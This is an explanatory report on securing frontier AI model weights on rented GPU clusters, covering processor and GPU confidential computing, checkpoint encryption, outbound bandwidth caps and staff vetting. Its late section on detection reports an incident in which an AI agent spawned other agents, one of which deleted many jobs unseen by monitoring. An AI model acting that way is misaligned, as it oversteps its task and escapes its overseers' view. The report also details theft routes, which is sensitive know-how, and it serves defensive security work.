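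Some attacks don't need physical access. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA in Germany published StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let a malicious administrator interfere with a confidential virtual machine through software. AMD released fixes, but the provider may have to install them on a rented server, so the lab should set a minimum version and withhold its keys from any machine running an older one.

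### Why the processor matters so much

A break in the processor's protection also threatens the GPU, because the GPU's driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine and shares a session key with the GPU. An attacker who takes over that virtual machine can send the GPU commands that look legitimate. Thiergart and colleagues therefore criticise Blackwell for relying on the processor to isolate memory and verify code.

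Outsiders also can't inspect much of the system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes an attempt to piece together how it works from incomplete public information. The researchers could modify and test one part of the driver, the only open-source component, but had to make reasoned guesses about some of the rest. They found security weaknesses and reported them to Nvidia. A state intelligence service could spend far more effort on the same problem and would have no reason to report what it found.

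Confidential computing also doesn't protect weights that the lab's own code exposes. If a training program saves an unencrypted checkpoint to the provider's storage, the provider can read the weights there despite the encryption in the GPU.

### What the draft SL5 Standard asks of the chips

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators such as GPUs to protect themselves even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. The table compares Blackwell with their main requirements, based on their assessment, Nvidia's white paper and the Blackwell tests.

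| What the accelerator must do | Blackwell |
|---|---|
| Prove its identity and firmware version with a key built into the chip | Available |
| Accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed | Available |
| Encrypt data that it sends to other accelerators | Available for eight GPUs in one server |
| Block the server from its memory without relying on the processor | Falls short |
| Check that the lab has approved all the code it runs | Falls short, because this check relies on the processor |
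| Detect or resist tampering wherever data is readable | Nvidia makes no promise against sophisticated attacks. |

Approving each piece of code separately isn't enough, because an attacker who controls the server could run approved operations in an unusual order that releases the weights. For example, one operation might copy some data and another might export it, although each is harmless in its normal place.

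Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to prevent this. The first is to have the accelerator's firmware check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require trusting the processor. The second is for the lab to combine many operations into larger programs and verify that none of these can leak data, alone or together. The lab could do this without waiting for the chip maker, but it would have to repeat the work whenever its training code changed, and frontier labs change their training code constantly.

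Even in a chip with all these features, the built-in keys only help if nobody copied them or altered the chip before delivery.

### Who would this stop if the provider were compromised?

The answer depends on whether the job fits inside the protected area. For a job on a single Blackwell server, confidential computing should stop most criminal groups that break into the provider remotely. Even if they controlled the management plane, they would see only encrypted data unless they could exploit a new flaw or one the provider had failed to patch. Confidential computing should also stop an administrator who misuses a login.

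A repair technician is harder to stop. The technician could easily afford the equipment for an attack like TEE.fail, but would also need administrator-level control, technical skill and time alone with the server. An accomplice on the provider's operations team could provide the control, and an AI agent might provide some of the skill. Confidential computing makes theft by a technician much more difficult, but the lab still has to make sure that nobody works on its servers unsupervised.

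Hardware protection probably won't stop a state that has people inside the provider. RAND gave an ordinary state operation (OC4) at most a 40% chance of breaking physical hardware protection. That estimate may now be too low for an interposer attack, because researchers have since shown that cheap interposers can defeat the protection on current servers. A top-priority state operation (OC5) could combine physical access with unknown flaws in firmware that outsiders can't inspect.

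For a full training run on thousands of Blackwell GPUs, the lab has to rely mainly on signed startup software, brokered access and encrypted network links. These can stop a thief who has stolen one administrator's password, but they are much weaker against a criminal, employee or spy who controls the whole management plane. A large rented Blackwell cluster therefore can't train at normal speed and still meet a strict reading of RAND's SL3 rule on third-party access.

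Until chips can protect a whole cluster, a lab could require confidential computing for work that fits in one server or rack, such as small fine-tuning jobs and running finished models.

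## How exposed are checkpoints on storage that the provider runs?

With default settings, the people who run a provider's storage can probably read a lab's checkpoints, even though the storage system encrypts its drives. A lab can prevent this by encrypting each checkpoint before it leaves the training servers. This works with today's technology because a stored file, unlike a model in training, doesn't have to be readable. But an attacker who controls the training servers can still get the key.

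### The path of a checkpoint

To save a checkpoint, each GPU copies its part of the model to its server's memory. The server may write the data to its own drives first so that training can continue. It then sends the data over the network to a parallel file system, which spreads files over many storage servers so that thousands of GPUs can write at once. Labs often copy some checkpoints to object storage, which suits large files that rarely change.

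Neoclouds usually buy parallel file systems from specialists such as VAST Data, WEKA and DDN. CoreWeave uses VAST for file storage and has built its own object store. The two companies are a useful example because both publish detailed documentation, although it contains their own claims, not independent test results. Other providers may set up their storage differently.

| Stop | Who can read a checkpoint that the lab has not encrypted? |
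|---|---|
| GPU and server memory | Anyone who controls the server |
| The server's own drives | Anyone who controls the server, or who removes an unencrypted drive |
| Network to the storage | Anyone who controls a network card or switch on the route, unless the connection is encrypted |
| Parallel file system | Storage administrators, anyone with a suitable login, and intruders who control the storage servers |
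| Object storage | The same groups, at the object storage service |
| Snapshots and backups | Anyone who could read the original, plus the staff of any second site |

Checkpoints can be exposed as they cross the network to storage. CoreWeave does not support encrypting traffic between a customer's programs and CoreWeave's shared file storage. On storage clusters reserved for one customer, CoreWeave leaves this encryption to the customer, who can turn on secure versions of the usual file protocols. CoreWeave also runs storage functions on its servers' BlueField cards, so an unencrypted checkpoint may pass through hardware that CoreWeave controls.

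### Who administers the file system?

VAST storage has a cluster administrator, who controls the whole system, and tenant administrators, who each manage one customer's part. According to VAST Data, only the cluster administrator can manage encryption keys. On a shared system, that person normally works for the provider.

CoreWeave has offered single-customer VAST clusters since March 2026, according to its *Dedicated VAST Storage* (2026). A lab that uses one gets its own hardware and manages the user accounts, but it still depends on VAST to manage the encryption keys and on CoreWeave to control which machines can reach the storage.

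VAST's encryption protects data on the drives, but its software has to handle that data in readable form. When a checkpoint arrives, the system encrypts it in 512-byte pieces and writes them to a fast buffer. VAST Data explains that the system later decrypts the pieces, looks for repeated or similar data to save space, re-encrypts the result and moves it to slower flash drives. Unless the lab encrypted the checkpoint first, the weights are readable in the storage servers' memory at least twice.

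VAST has taken sensible steps to protect the keys. No command can display them, and the system disables debugging tools that could inspect its memory and blocks unapproved additions to its operating system kernel. But an administrator may not need the keys, because the file system decrypts files for anyone with permission to read them, and an administrator can probably grant that permission.

Encrypted drives also don't protect against stolen logins or the faulty access settings that SemiAnalysis found on some storage servers, because the server decrypts the data for the wrong customer. Nanos and colleagues also describe storage set up so that customers could reach the physical network beneath the virtual one meant to separate them.

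### Object storage and backups

CoreWeave encrypts the contents of its object store by default, but not file names, tags or the names of the buckets that contain the files, so a lab shouldn't give a file a name that reveals which model it contains or how far training has progressed.

CoreWeave also runs a cache on each server that keeps local copies of recently used objects. CoreWeave encrypts the drives that hold these copies. But traffic between the customer's programs and the cache, or between caches on different servers, is unencrypted by default, so CoreWeave relies on keeping customers' networks apart to protect it.

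CoreWeave does not back up objects off-site, and each object stays in one zone unless the customer arranges otherwise. A lab that wants its checkpoints to survive a fire therefore has to make a second copy and protect it at another site. Data in CoreWeave's archive class may leave the original data centre, so a lab that doesn't check this before using the archive may not know which building holds its weights.

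### How many copies does a run create?

If a model had 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), storing them at 2 bytes each would take 4 TB. A checkpoint is larger because it also includes the optimiser state, which is needed to resume training properly.

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 4 TB |
| More precise copy of the weights | 4 | 8 TB |
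| Two running averages that guide each update | 8 | 16 TB |
| Whole checkpoint | 14 | 28 TB |

A thief needs only the first 4 TB to run the model, and the rest is useful for continuing training.

Labs have to save checkpoints often because training runs fail often. Meta's Llama 3 run was interrupted nearly eight times a day. If each interruption lost, on average, half the time between two checkpoints, the run would have lost almost four hours a day with hourly checkpoints and almost two with half-hourly ones.

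Suppose the lab saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and keeps only the latest two on CoreWeave's shared file storage. Under its published schedule, CoreWeave takes a snapshot of the volume every six hours and keeps it for 72 hours, so 12 snapshots exist at any time. Each snapshot preserves the volume as it was at that moment, including two checkpoints that the lab has since deleted or soon will. The file system can therefore hold 26 checkpoints, 24 in snapshots and two current ones, which total 728 TB before any space-saving.

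If the lab also copies one checkpoint a day to object storage and keeps them all, a 100-day run adds 100 copies, or 2,800 TB. By the end, the provider's storage holds about 126 full copies of the weights, although the lab's engineers may think the file system holds only two.

The early copies are less valuable, because a checkpoint from the tenth day contains a much weaker model than the final one. But the snapshots all date from the last three days, so near the end of a long run they are almost as good as the finished model. The lab could save space by reducing older checkpoints to just their weights, which would cut the 2,800 TB to 400 TB, but each file would still give a thief a complete copy of the model's weights.

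Snapshots are also useful because they let a lab recover from a mistaken deletion, or from an intruder who tries to sabotage the run by destroying its checkpoints. Turning them off would reduce the number of copies but make the run more fragile, so encrypting the copies is usually better.

### Three kinds of encryption

The three options differ mainly in where the encryption takes place and who controls the key.

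| | Storage system encrypts with the provider's keys | Provider's software encrypts with the lab's keys | Lab encrypts before sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can still read the weights? | Storage administrators, intruders who control the storage servers, and anyone with a suitable login | Anyone who controls the provider's software while it has the key, or who steals the necessary login and key | Anyone who controls the training servers or the lab's key system |
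| Speed | Probably little effect on the lab | Probably little effect on the lab | Uses some of the training servers' processor time |
| Deduplication (storing repeated data only once) | Works across all data that shares a key | Works only within data that shares a key | Mostly stops working |
| Recovery after a failure | The provider can restore data without the lab | The lab must have the right key available | The lab must give its key to each replacement server |

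**Encryption with the provider's keys** is CoreWeave's default for file and object storage. It protects against someone who steals a drive, but not against someone who uses the storage system normally. VAST's internal option uses one set of keys for the whole cluster, according to VAST Data's *Overview of Encryption of Data at Rest*. An outside key manager allows separate keys for each customer or directory.

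In August 2025, CoreWeave added an option for labs to supply their own encryption keys to its object store (CoreWeave, 2025). The lab sends a key with each request, and CoreWeave's software uses it to encrypt or decrypt the file. CoreWeave then keeps only a hash of the key, a short value that can confirm the key but can't be used to recreate it. A thief who reaches the storage later therefore finds only encrypted data, but an intruder who controls the software during a request could copy both the key and the weights.

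When a lab uses CoreWeave's local cache, this encryption happens on the lab's own server. CoreWeave says that even the server's administrator can't read cached data without the key. That may be true of data on the drive, but an attacker who controls the server could copy the key when the lab uses it. A lab that chooses this encryption should also enforce it with a rule for the whole bucket, which CoreWeave allows, because otherwise one forgotten setting would leave a checkpoint under the provider's key.

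VAST's storage system instead fetches keys from an outside key manager when it starts or when one of its servers takes over from another, then keeps them in memory for as long as it runs. This avoids a delay on every read and write, but it leaves the keys in the provider's machines. The lab can withdraw a key when a contract ends, but can't stop the provider's software from using it before then.

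It is unclear whether each lab can bring its own key manager to a shared VAST system. VAST Data says in one place that a cluster can have only one key manager, and that it plans to allow one per customer in version 5.6 or later. Elsewhere, it says that each customer can already have a separate one. A lab should have the provider demonstrate this on the version it runs, and should also make sure that its own data is not in the system's default tenant, which VAST Data's *Managing Encryption Groups and Keys* excludes from outside key management.

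CoreWeave tells buyers to ask every provider whether customers can manage the keys for stored model weights. On CoreWeave itself, customers can supply keys for object storage, but VAST manages the keys on both the shared and the single-customer file systems. Parallel file systems can support customer-managed keys. Google Cloud's *Customer-managed encryption keys for Managed Lustre* describes a service that uses the customer's keys for both files and file names.

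If the lab encrypts checkpoints on its training servers, the provider's network and storage handle only unreadable data. Done properly, encryption should prevent even a state that has broken into the storage company from reading the checkpoints, unless it also attacks the training servers or the lab's key system. Confidential computing could help protect the key on the training servers.

Encrypting checkpoints seems to slow training only slightly. On a cluster of 1,000 servers, each would have to encrypt 28 GB of the example checkpoint. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 GB per second for encrypted transfers to a GPU. At that rate, each server would need eight seconds every half hour, and it could do much of the work while training continued. They measured a different task, so the lab would need to run its own test.

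Encryption makes deduplication less effective because properly encrypted data looks random, even when the original contains repetition. The loss may not matter much for checkpoints, since training changes the weights constantly and two checkpoints probably have few identical parts. It would matter more if the lab often stored several copies of the same file.

Recovery needs the most planning. When a server fails, its replacement has to prove its identity and get the key before it can load a checkpoint. Thousands of GPUs may sit idle if the lab's key system is down, and if the lab loses the key entirely, it loses the checkpoint. The lab therefore needs several well-protected copies of its keys, at least below SL5. At SL5, RAND bars alternative ways to recover keys.

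### Deleted files and discarded drives

Deleting a checkpoint does not immediately remove it from the provider's storage. Older snapshots may still contain it. When a customer deletes a whole volume, CoreWeave keeps the data for about 24 hours, and someone with the right permissions can reattach the volume during that time. This helps customers recover from accidental deletions, but an intruder could also look for checkpoints there.

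Failed and worn-out drives are a risk for longer. RAND describes storage devices discarded without being wiped or destroyed as an "easy and low-risk" opportunity for attackers. But VAST's storage system encrypts data and spreads it across many drives in 256-kilobyte pieces, so a thief would need the key and a large number of drives to rebuild a checkpoint.

Drives inside the training servers may be easier to read. On bare metal, the lab has to make sure they are encrypted. It can create a new random key each time a server starts and keep that key only in memory, so the drive becomes unreadable when the server loses power. The lab then can't recover a checkpoint from the drive after a power failure, but it can use the copy on the parallel file system.

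A storage system can also erase data by destroying the key that encrypts it. VAST says its method follows US government guidelines for wiping storage devices, but the method requires a separate key for each customer. CoreWeave's shared file storage uses keys for the whole cluster, so destroying them to erase one lab's data would erase everyone else's too. A lab that leaves this service has to rely on ordinary deletion and on CoreWeave's treatment of old drives.

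VAST lets an administrator deactivate a key, which is reversible, or revoke it, which permanently deletes it. A new key protects only new data, so a lab that suspects theft of the old key also has to replace its older checkpoints.

A lab that encrypts its own checkpoints can avoid most of these problems by using a different key for each one. When it no longer needs a checkpoint, it destroys every copy of its key, which makes the file unreadable in the live system, in all the snapshots and on any drive that later leaves the building. The contract should still require the provider to destroy failed drives on site and record their serial numbers, because a technician might otherwise return them to the manufacturer for a warranty replacement.

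### What support staff can reach

Staff from both the neocloud and its storage company, such as VAST, may upgrade and repair the storage systems. CoreWeave offers customers of its single-customer clusters a formal document that divides the responsibilities. Before signing, a lab should check that the document covers whether VAST's engineers can log in remotely, who approves each session and what files they may take away. VAST turns off full memory dumps, which removes one way for readable weights to end up in a support file.

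The lab also needs a record of what support staff do. On these clusters, audit logging is off by default, and CoreWeave does not configure or keep the logs for the customer. Once the lab turns logging on, the logs can record who reads, changes or deletes files and what administrators do. The lab should start sending these logs to its own systems before it saves the first checkpoint. For the object store, CoreWeave still offers audit logs only to some customers.

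If the lab has encrypted its checkpoints, a support engineer can copy them without learning much, but can still delete or damage them. The lab can detect damage by storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each file elsewhere, and it can recover if it has a second copy that the engineer can't reach.

### What SL3 and SL4 would require

Some default settings fall short even of SL2. At SL2, RAND does not allow readable weights to travel over unencrypted connections. On a strict reading, a lab that saves unencrypted checkpoints to CoreWeave's shared file storage would break this rule, because the service does not encrypt that traffic. A single-customer cluster would also fail SL2 while its audit logging is off, because SL2 requires a record of all direct access to the weights.

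SL3 bans machines shared with other organisations, which rules out shared file systems. RAND makes no exception for encrypted copies, and the ban also covers devices that hold the keys to the weights.

SL3 also limits weight storage to a small number of centrally managed places and requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy. These rules are hard to follow with automatic snapshots and a run that saves a checkpoint every half hour. RAND allows one approval to cover a fixed number of copies, so a lab could perhaps approve a whole schedule in advance if it counted the snapshots too.

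Among CoreWeave's products, a single-customer VAST cluster comes closest to SL3 if the lab encrypts its checkpoints to satisfy the rule on third-party access. The cluster supports both file and object storage, so the lab would not need the shared object store. CoreWeave's *Dedicated VAST storage* recommends the shared products for most AI work and the single-customer version for customers with strict compliance requirements. A lab that wants SL3 has such requirements and should expect to do more of the administration itself.

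At SL4, the storage has to be inside the same protected setup as the GPUs. RAND also requires protection against eavesdropping, including simple attacks that pick up signals given off by the equipment. In addition, it requires hardware that protects the monitoring logs and limits how fast data can leave. Ordinary checkpoints, even at 28 TB every half hour, don't conflict with that limit because they stay inside the setup. But remote support and archives in other buildings conflict with the setup's isolation.

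Making an off-site backup then means deliberately exporting the whole model. The lab can build a second protected setup and carry encrypted drives between the two, or it can keep everything at one site and accept that a fire might destroy months of training.

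## Could monitoring and limits on outbound traffic stop a theft?

A strict limit on outbound traffic can make stealing the weights over the network take months instead of minutes, which gives a lab time to notice. The limit is practical for training at a single site, because a run sends out little besides logs and results. But on a rented cluster, the provider usually controls the equipment that would enforce the limit, and a network limit doesn't prevent someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

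### How long does it take to copy the weights?

The idea works because weights are so large. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, a thief can't have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever attack they used. The earlier example model, with 2 trillion parameters, takes up 4 TB, or 32 trillion bits, so a thief with sole use of a 100 Gb/s link could copy it in 320 seconds.

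A thief can also shrink the weights before transferring them. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file size and transfer time to a quarter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka suggesting that about 1 bit per parameter is probably feasible if the thief can retrain the model afterwards.

| Outbound speed | 16 bits per parameter (4 TB) | 4 bits (1 TB) | 1 bit (0.25 TB) |
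|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | 5 minutes | 80 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 10 Gb/s | 53 minutes | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 Gb/s | 9 hours | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 Mb/s | 37 days | 9 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 Mb/s | 370 days | 93 days | 23 days |

A lab defending against a state should plan for the last column, because a state has the computing power to repair a damaged model. To make even a 1-bit copy take a year to steal, the lab would have to limit outbound traffic to about 63 kilobits per second, roughly the speed of a dial-up modem.

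### What does a cluster need to send out?

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2024) argues for such limits, mainly on servers that run finished models, which have to send text to users. A service that generates a trillion tokens a day at about 4 bytes each would send out 4 TB a day, so any cap high enough for the service would also let someone steal the example model in a day.

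To address this, Greenblatt proposes compressing the text with a weaker model that the lab doesn't mind losing. Copies of the weaker model run on both sides of the boundary and make the same predictions, so the protected servers only need to send corrections. He thought the compressed text might take 0.1 bits per token in an optimistic case. The service would then send 12.5 GB a day, and a thief who used the whole allowance would need 320 days to steal the weights.

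Training needs much less outbound traffic, because the bulky training data flows in. The cluster still sends out progress measurements, error reports, test results and traffic from engineers' remote sessions. The largest regular flow may be the provider's own monitoring. If 10,000 GPUs each report 100 readings of 8 bytes every ten seconds, they produce 6.4 Mb/s, and a thief with the same bandwidth could take the 4 TB in 58 days. A lab that wants a 1 Mb/s cap therefore has to get its provider to analyse the readings inside the cluster and send out only summaries and alarms.

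Backups and the finished model are harder to send under a cap on outbound traffic. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests a link slow enough to reveal a theft but fast enough for regular backups. That compromise is awkward for a frontier model, because each backup of the weights alone would take 37 days at 10 Mb/s. Greenblatt suggests physically moving the weights from the training site to the site that will run the model. This takes longer to organise, but it is rarely needed and the lab can guard the drives.

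### Why training across several sites conflicts with the cap

Labs can split a run between sites by having each site process different data. The sites then exchange gradients, the corrections that training makes to every parameter. At 2 bytes per parameter, a full set of gradients for the example model is 4 TB, the same size as the weights. Exchanging it once a minute would require a link of about 530 Gb/s. Even a daily exchange would require 370 Mb/s, and a thief could use the same link to take the weights in a day.

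*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers bandwidth limits as a way to prevent developers from secretly combining small groups of chips into a large training run. It suggests that a ten-hour wait for each exchange of gradients might be enough to deter them. A thief would accept a ten-hour wait, so a cap has to be far stricter to prevent theft than to make distributed training impractical.

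The lab could instead treat the sites as one protected area and cap only the traffic that leaves it, but it would have to trust the long-distance link and the security of every site. The draft SL5 Standard currently forbids this arrangement for Weight Enclaves, the isolated areas that hold the weights. A lab that can't rent enough GPUs in one place may therefore have to choose between a larger run and a strict cap.

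### Caps in the draft standard and at Anthropic

The hardware-enforced cap around the draft standard's Weight Enclave depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, as Thiergart and colleagues state. Otherwise, the lab needs different controls. Single-site training meets this condition well, but a busy public service may not.

The draft tells each lab to choose its own limit on outbound bandwidth based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and lists the exact thresholds as an open question. To save bandwidth, a lab could remove a model's private reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. It could also have its strongest model send out only a plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out.

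Anthropic already limits outbound traffic, but has published little about how strict the limits are. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them "preliminary" and more experimental than the company's other new controls. Anthropic aimed to lower the limits until even a thief who had broken into much of its system would struggle to take the weights before someone noticed. Setting the limits had the early benefit of forcing the company to work out what data was leaving its systems.

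In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still claimed only that the limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect. The August report lists these limits again, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is. But Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls listed and did not reveal which six. Anthropic also warned that protecting weights is getting harder as the company adds computing power from providers whose security varies in maturity.

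It is unclear whether Anthropic's bandwidth limits extend to rented clusters. The 2025 document lists controls that outside partners must match when they host Anthropic's models. The list includes audit logs and penetration tests but not bandwidth limits.

Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that his proposal would cheaply force thieves to get past the data centre's physical security. He saw about a 60% chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. These are personal estimates from 2024, and he says he is not a security expert.

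### Who controls the cap on a rented cluster?

If the cap is only a software setting, anyone who controls the switch can change it. An intruder could raise the limit from 1 Mb/s to 100 Gb/s, copy the weights in about five minutes and put the old setting back. On a rented cluster, the provider's network administrators can do this, and so can anyone who has broken into the part of the provider's management plane that controls the switch.

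The provider also has little commercial reason to offer slow links. CoreWeave advertises that customers can train in one region and deploy in another, which is much more convenient with a fast connection. It doesn't mention a cap on outbound traffic in its account of how it secures its cloud, and a lab that wants one would have to ask for it.

The lab can leave monitoring to the provider, have the logs sent to its own systems, or install its own equipment at the boundary.

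| | Provider-run monitoring | Logs streamed to the lab | Boundary equipment owned and sealed by the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the cap? | Provider | Provider | Lab |
| Who can spot an unusual transfer? | Provider | Both, if the provider's equipment records it | Lab, using its own counters |
| What could an intruder in the management plane do? | Raise the cap and perhaps alter the logs | Raise the cap and stop or falsify new entries | Look for a route around the equipment |
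| Main drawback | The lab has to trust the provider's staff and systems | The lab needs people or software to read the logs | The lab needs space on site and control over the cabling |

Streaming is a cheap improvement, but the stream is only as reliable as the equipment that produces it. The lab should treat any gap in the stream as an alarm and compare the provider's traffic counts with those from its own servers.

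Neither the lab nor the cloud provider can interpret the traffic well alone. If the lab encrypts what it sends, the provider can see that 4 TB has left but not whether it was a planned backup. The lab knows which transfers it planned, but it may not see traffic that an intruder sends through the provider's switches. They need a shared list of expected transfers and a contact on each side who can answer at any hour.

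Equipment owned by the lab protects best. The lab could put a device in a locked cage where the cluster's network leaves the building, with an outbound port that physically can't exceed the cap. Greenblatt suggests splitting the light in the outgoing fibre so that several independent monitors can count the traffic. The monitors could be simple machines with a screen and no internet connection, ideally built from different hardware so that one tampered component can't compromise them all. Training data could come in over one-way cables.

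Seals and cameras can show whether someone has opened the cage, but not whether someone has laid another cable that bypasses it. The lab therefore needs the provider and the site owner to identify every line that leaves the cluster, and its own staff to check those lines regularly. This is much easier at a single-lab site than in a building where several tenants' cables share the same ducts.

### Would anyone notice in time?

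Fluidstack advertises that its engineers respond within 15 minutes, but a theft at the full speed of a 100 Gb/s link would be over about ten minutes before that. The equipment therefore has to cut the connection automatically, and the contract has to allow this without a phone call first. If training runs at a single site, a false alarm should cause little disruption because the GPUs can keep training while the outside connection is down.

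A thief could steal the weights slowly. The Cloud Hopper campaign ran for about two years before investigators began to piece it together. In that time, a thief with a 1 Mb/s link could copy the 4 TB almost twice. The lab therefore also needs to limit the total amount of data that leaves over a month or a whole run.

A limit on outbound traffic is surprisingly effective. Suppose the cluster normally sends 0.2 Mb/s under a 1 Mb/s cap. A thief who used all the remaining capacity would raise monthly traffic to five times its normal level, which should be obvious. A thief who added only 10%, to hide in normal variation, would need about 13 years to copy the weights at 4 bits per parameter, or three years at 1 bit.

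Greenblatt also suggests regularly rearranging the weights in ways that don't change the model's answers, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. Training already changes the weights constantly, which has a similar effect. But a thief could avoid both problems by copying from a single saved checkpoint, if that checkpoint stays available long enough.

The thief could also replace legitimate traffic instead of adding to it, for instance by hiding pieces of the weights in a model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking those answers and allowing a message out only in response to a request. By October 2026, Anthropic had a prototype that checked whether its models' outputs came from the expected weights. Both methods are designed for finished models. During training, a lab could require logs to use a fixed format,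 such as numbers with only a few digits, that leaves little room for hidden data.

These defenses work only if the monitoring covers the right machines. The commentary on ai.rud.is describes an incident in which an employee gave an AI agent a task on an Anthropic cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted many jobs. None of this activity appeared in Anthropic's automated monitoring, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. A theft of weights could be harder to discover because copying leaves the originals in place.

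Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. On a rented cluster, those records would be incomplete without the provider's management logs.

### Routes that a cap misses

A single drive can hold 4 TB, so someone who carries one full of weights out of the building in ten minutes moves them at an average of 53 Gb/s. Greenblatt proposes a building with one exit, where guards search and scan everyone who leaves. Technicians would work in groups of five and watch each other. He admits that scanners could miss storage devices that contain no metal. Encrypting checkpoints also reduces the risk of theft on drives.

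A management network may have its own internet connection, separate from the capped link, so that engineers can reach servers when the main network fails. If that connection runs at 1 Gb/s, an intruder could send 4 TB through it in about nine hours. The site owner's building controls and the storage company's remote support may use further connections. The lab has to apply one limit to all connections combined, and should also restrict what the training servers can send to these networks. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends internal limits of this kind as well as a cap at the boundary.

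A hidden mobile modem with a 50 Mb/s upload speed could send the weights out by radio in about a week. Greenblatt would build radio shielding into the data centre, which is easier in a new building than in one that a neocloud already leases.

An attacker who controls the cluster can run the model there and send out only its answers, which may be small enough to fit under even a very strict cap on outbound traffic. Greenblatt considers this probably much less harmful than losing the weights, because the lab can end the attacker's access once it discovers the intrusion.

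## Can a provider vet its staff and contractors well enough?

A cap on outbound traffic does little against someone who is allowed into the building and can carry a drive out. A neocloud can probably screen its people well enough to keep out known criminals and notice some disgruntled employees. It can't reliably detect a spy prepared by a state, or a technician who was honest when hired but accepts a bribe three years later. Reducing the number of people who can reach readable weights usually helps more than stricter screening.

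### Who can touch a rented cluster?

| Group | Usual employer | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Platform engineers | Neocloud | Use the management plane to restart servers or change their firmware, often remotely |
| Data-centre technicians | Neocloud or a contractor | Open servers, replace drives and attach devices |
| Storage support engineers | Storage company | Log in to the systems that hold checkpoints |
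| Repair staff | Server maker | Handle faulty machines, take parts away and request diagnostic files |
| Guards, electricians and cooling engineers | Site owner or its contractors | Let people in, work near the servers and cut the power |
| Construction crews | Builders and their subcontractors | Lay cables or hide a device while the provider expands the site |

Vetting a neocloud's own staff may be a smaller task than vetting its contractors. CoreWeave had 881 employees at the end of 2024, according to its 2025 share prospectus. It has grown a lot since then, and doubled its active power in the first nine months of 2026 alone. Crusoe had several thousand construction workers on its campus in Abilene, Texas, in 2025. Few of them would need to touch a working server, but a provider that expands a site in stages may have builders working close to a training run.

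CoreWeave says people may enter its data centres only if they have work to do there and a manager has approved the reason. Its employees identify themselves biometrically, and it requires the companies that host its equipment to follow SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These are sensible entry rules, but CoreWeave's public description of its data-centre security doesn't mention background checks, so a lab would have to ask who gets checked, by whom and how often.

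### What RAND asks at SL3, SL4 and SL5

SL2 is not meant to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 is the first level that deals with them. The organisation needs an insider threat programme, security training for employees and a way for them to report risks. It must also tell employees that it monitors their interactions with the weights, and hire an outside team to test what a malicious insider could do.

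SL4 calls for a more advanced programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity, which could include a staged bribe offer. At SL5, RAND mainly adds personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material, and supervision of everyone on site, so that security depends less on judging whether each person is trustworthy.

An insider threat programme is harder to run across several companies. According to NIST's catalogue of security controls, some kinds of insider crime often follow workplace problems, such as continuing disgruntlement or conflicts with colleagues. On a rented cluster, those problems appear in the neocloud's or the site owner's personnel records, which the lab can't see. Privacy law may prevent the employer from sharing the details. The contract can still require the employer to withdraw someone's access when it has concerns, and to tell the lab when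 it does.

### The five sensitivity tiers in the draft SL5 Standard

The draft SL5 Standard assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, depending on its access to the protected models and to critical security systems. These levels run from ordinary corporate access to "custodians" of the weights and are separate from RAND's SL1 to SL5.

| Tier | Screening | Additional obligations |
|---|---|---|
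| 1 and 2 | A detailed disclosure form, periodic criminal checks and account audits | Sign a confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring |
| 3 | The same form, with closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and with references | Accept that some actions need a second person's approval, and report travel |
| 5 | Interviews and the most intensive monitoring | Follow special rules for handling weights and accept restrictions after leaving |

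The form is a private version of the SF-86, the questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. The government's version covers past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, finances and drug use, among other things. A company using the private version has to rely on sources it can lawfully consult. Employers repeat the screening every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest, and sooner if monitoring raises a concern or someone moves to a more sensitive job.

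People in the fourth tier need an escort in the secure area even though they have passed the interviews, and people in the fifth may not be there alone. Operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian. The draft justifies this partly by the weakness of private vetting, so even its most demanding screening is meant to be combined with other controls.

The system would be expensive for a neocloud mainly because of outside workers. The draft also assigns tiers to outside developers and system integrators. A provider that uses whichever repair technician is available that day would have to escort each one or request the same few vetted technicians.

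### What may a private employer check?

American employers can check a great deal with the applicant's permission, including identity, education, past jobs and court records. If they use a background-check company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires written notice and consent, and they must show applicants the report before rejecting them because of it. But they generally can't search the FBI's criminal records or intelligence files.

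Other laws restrict what employers may ask and how they may use the answers. Federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors and generally forbids rejecting someone because of national origin. It also bars medical questions before a job offer, so a private version of the SF-86 can't simply copy the government's questions about mental health. California makes most employers wait until after a conditional offer to ask about criminal history. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, which affects the use of biometric doors. The draft SL5 Standard lists monitoring in these two states as an open question.

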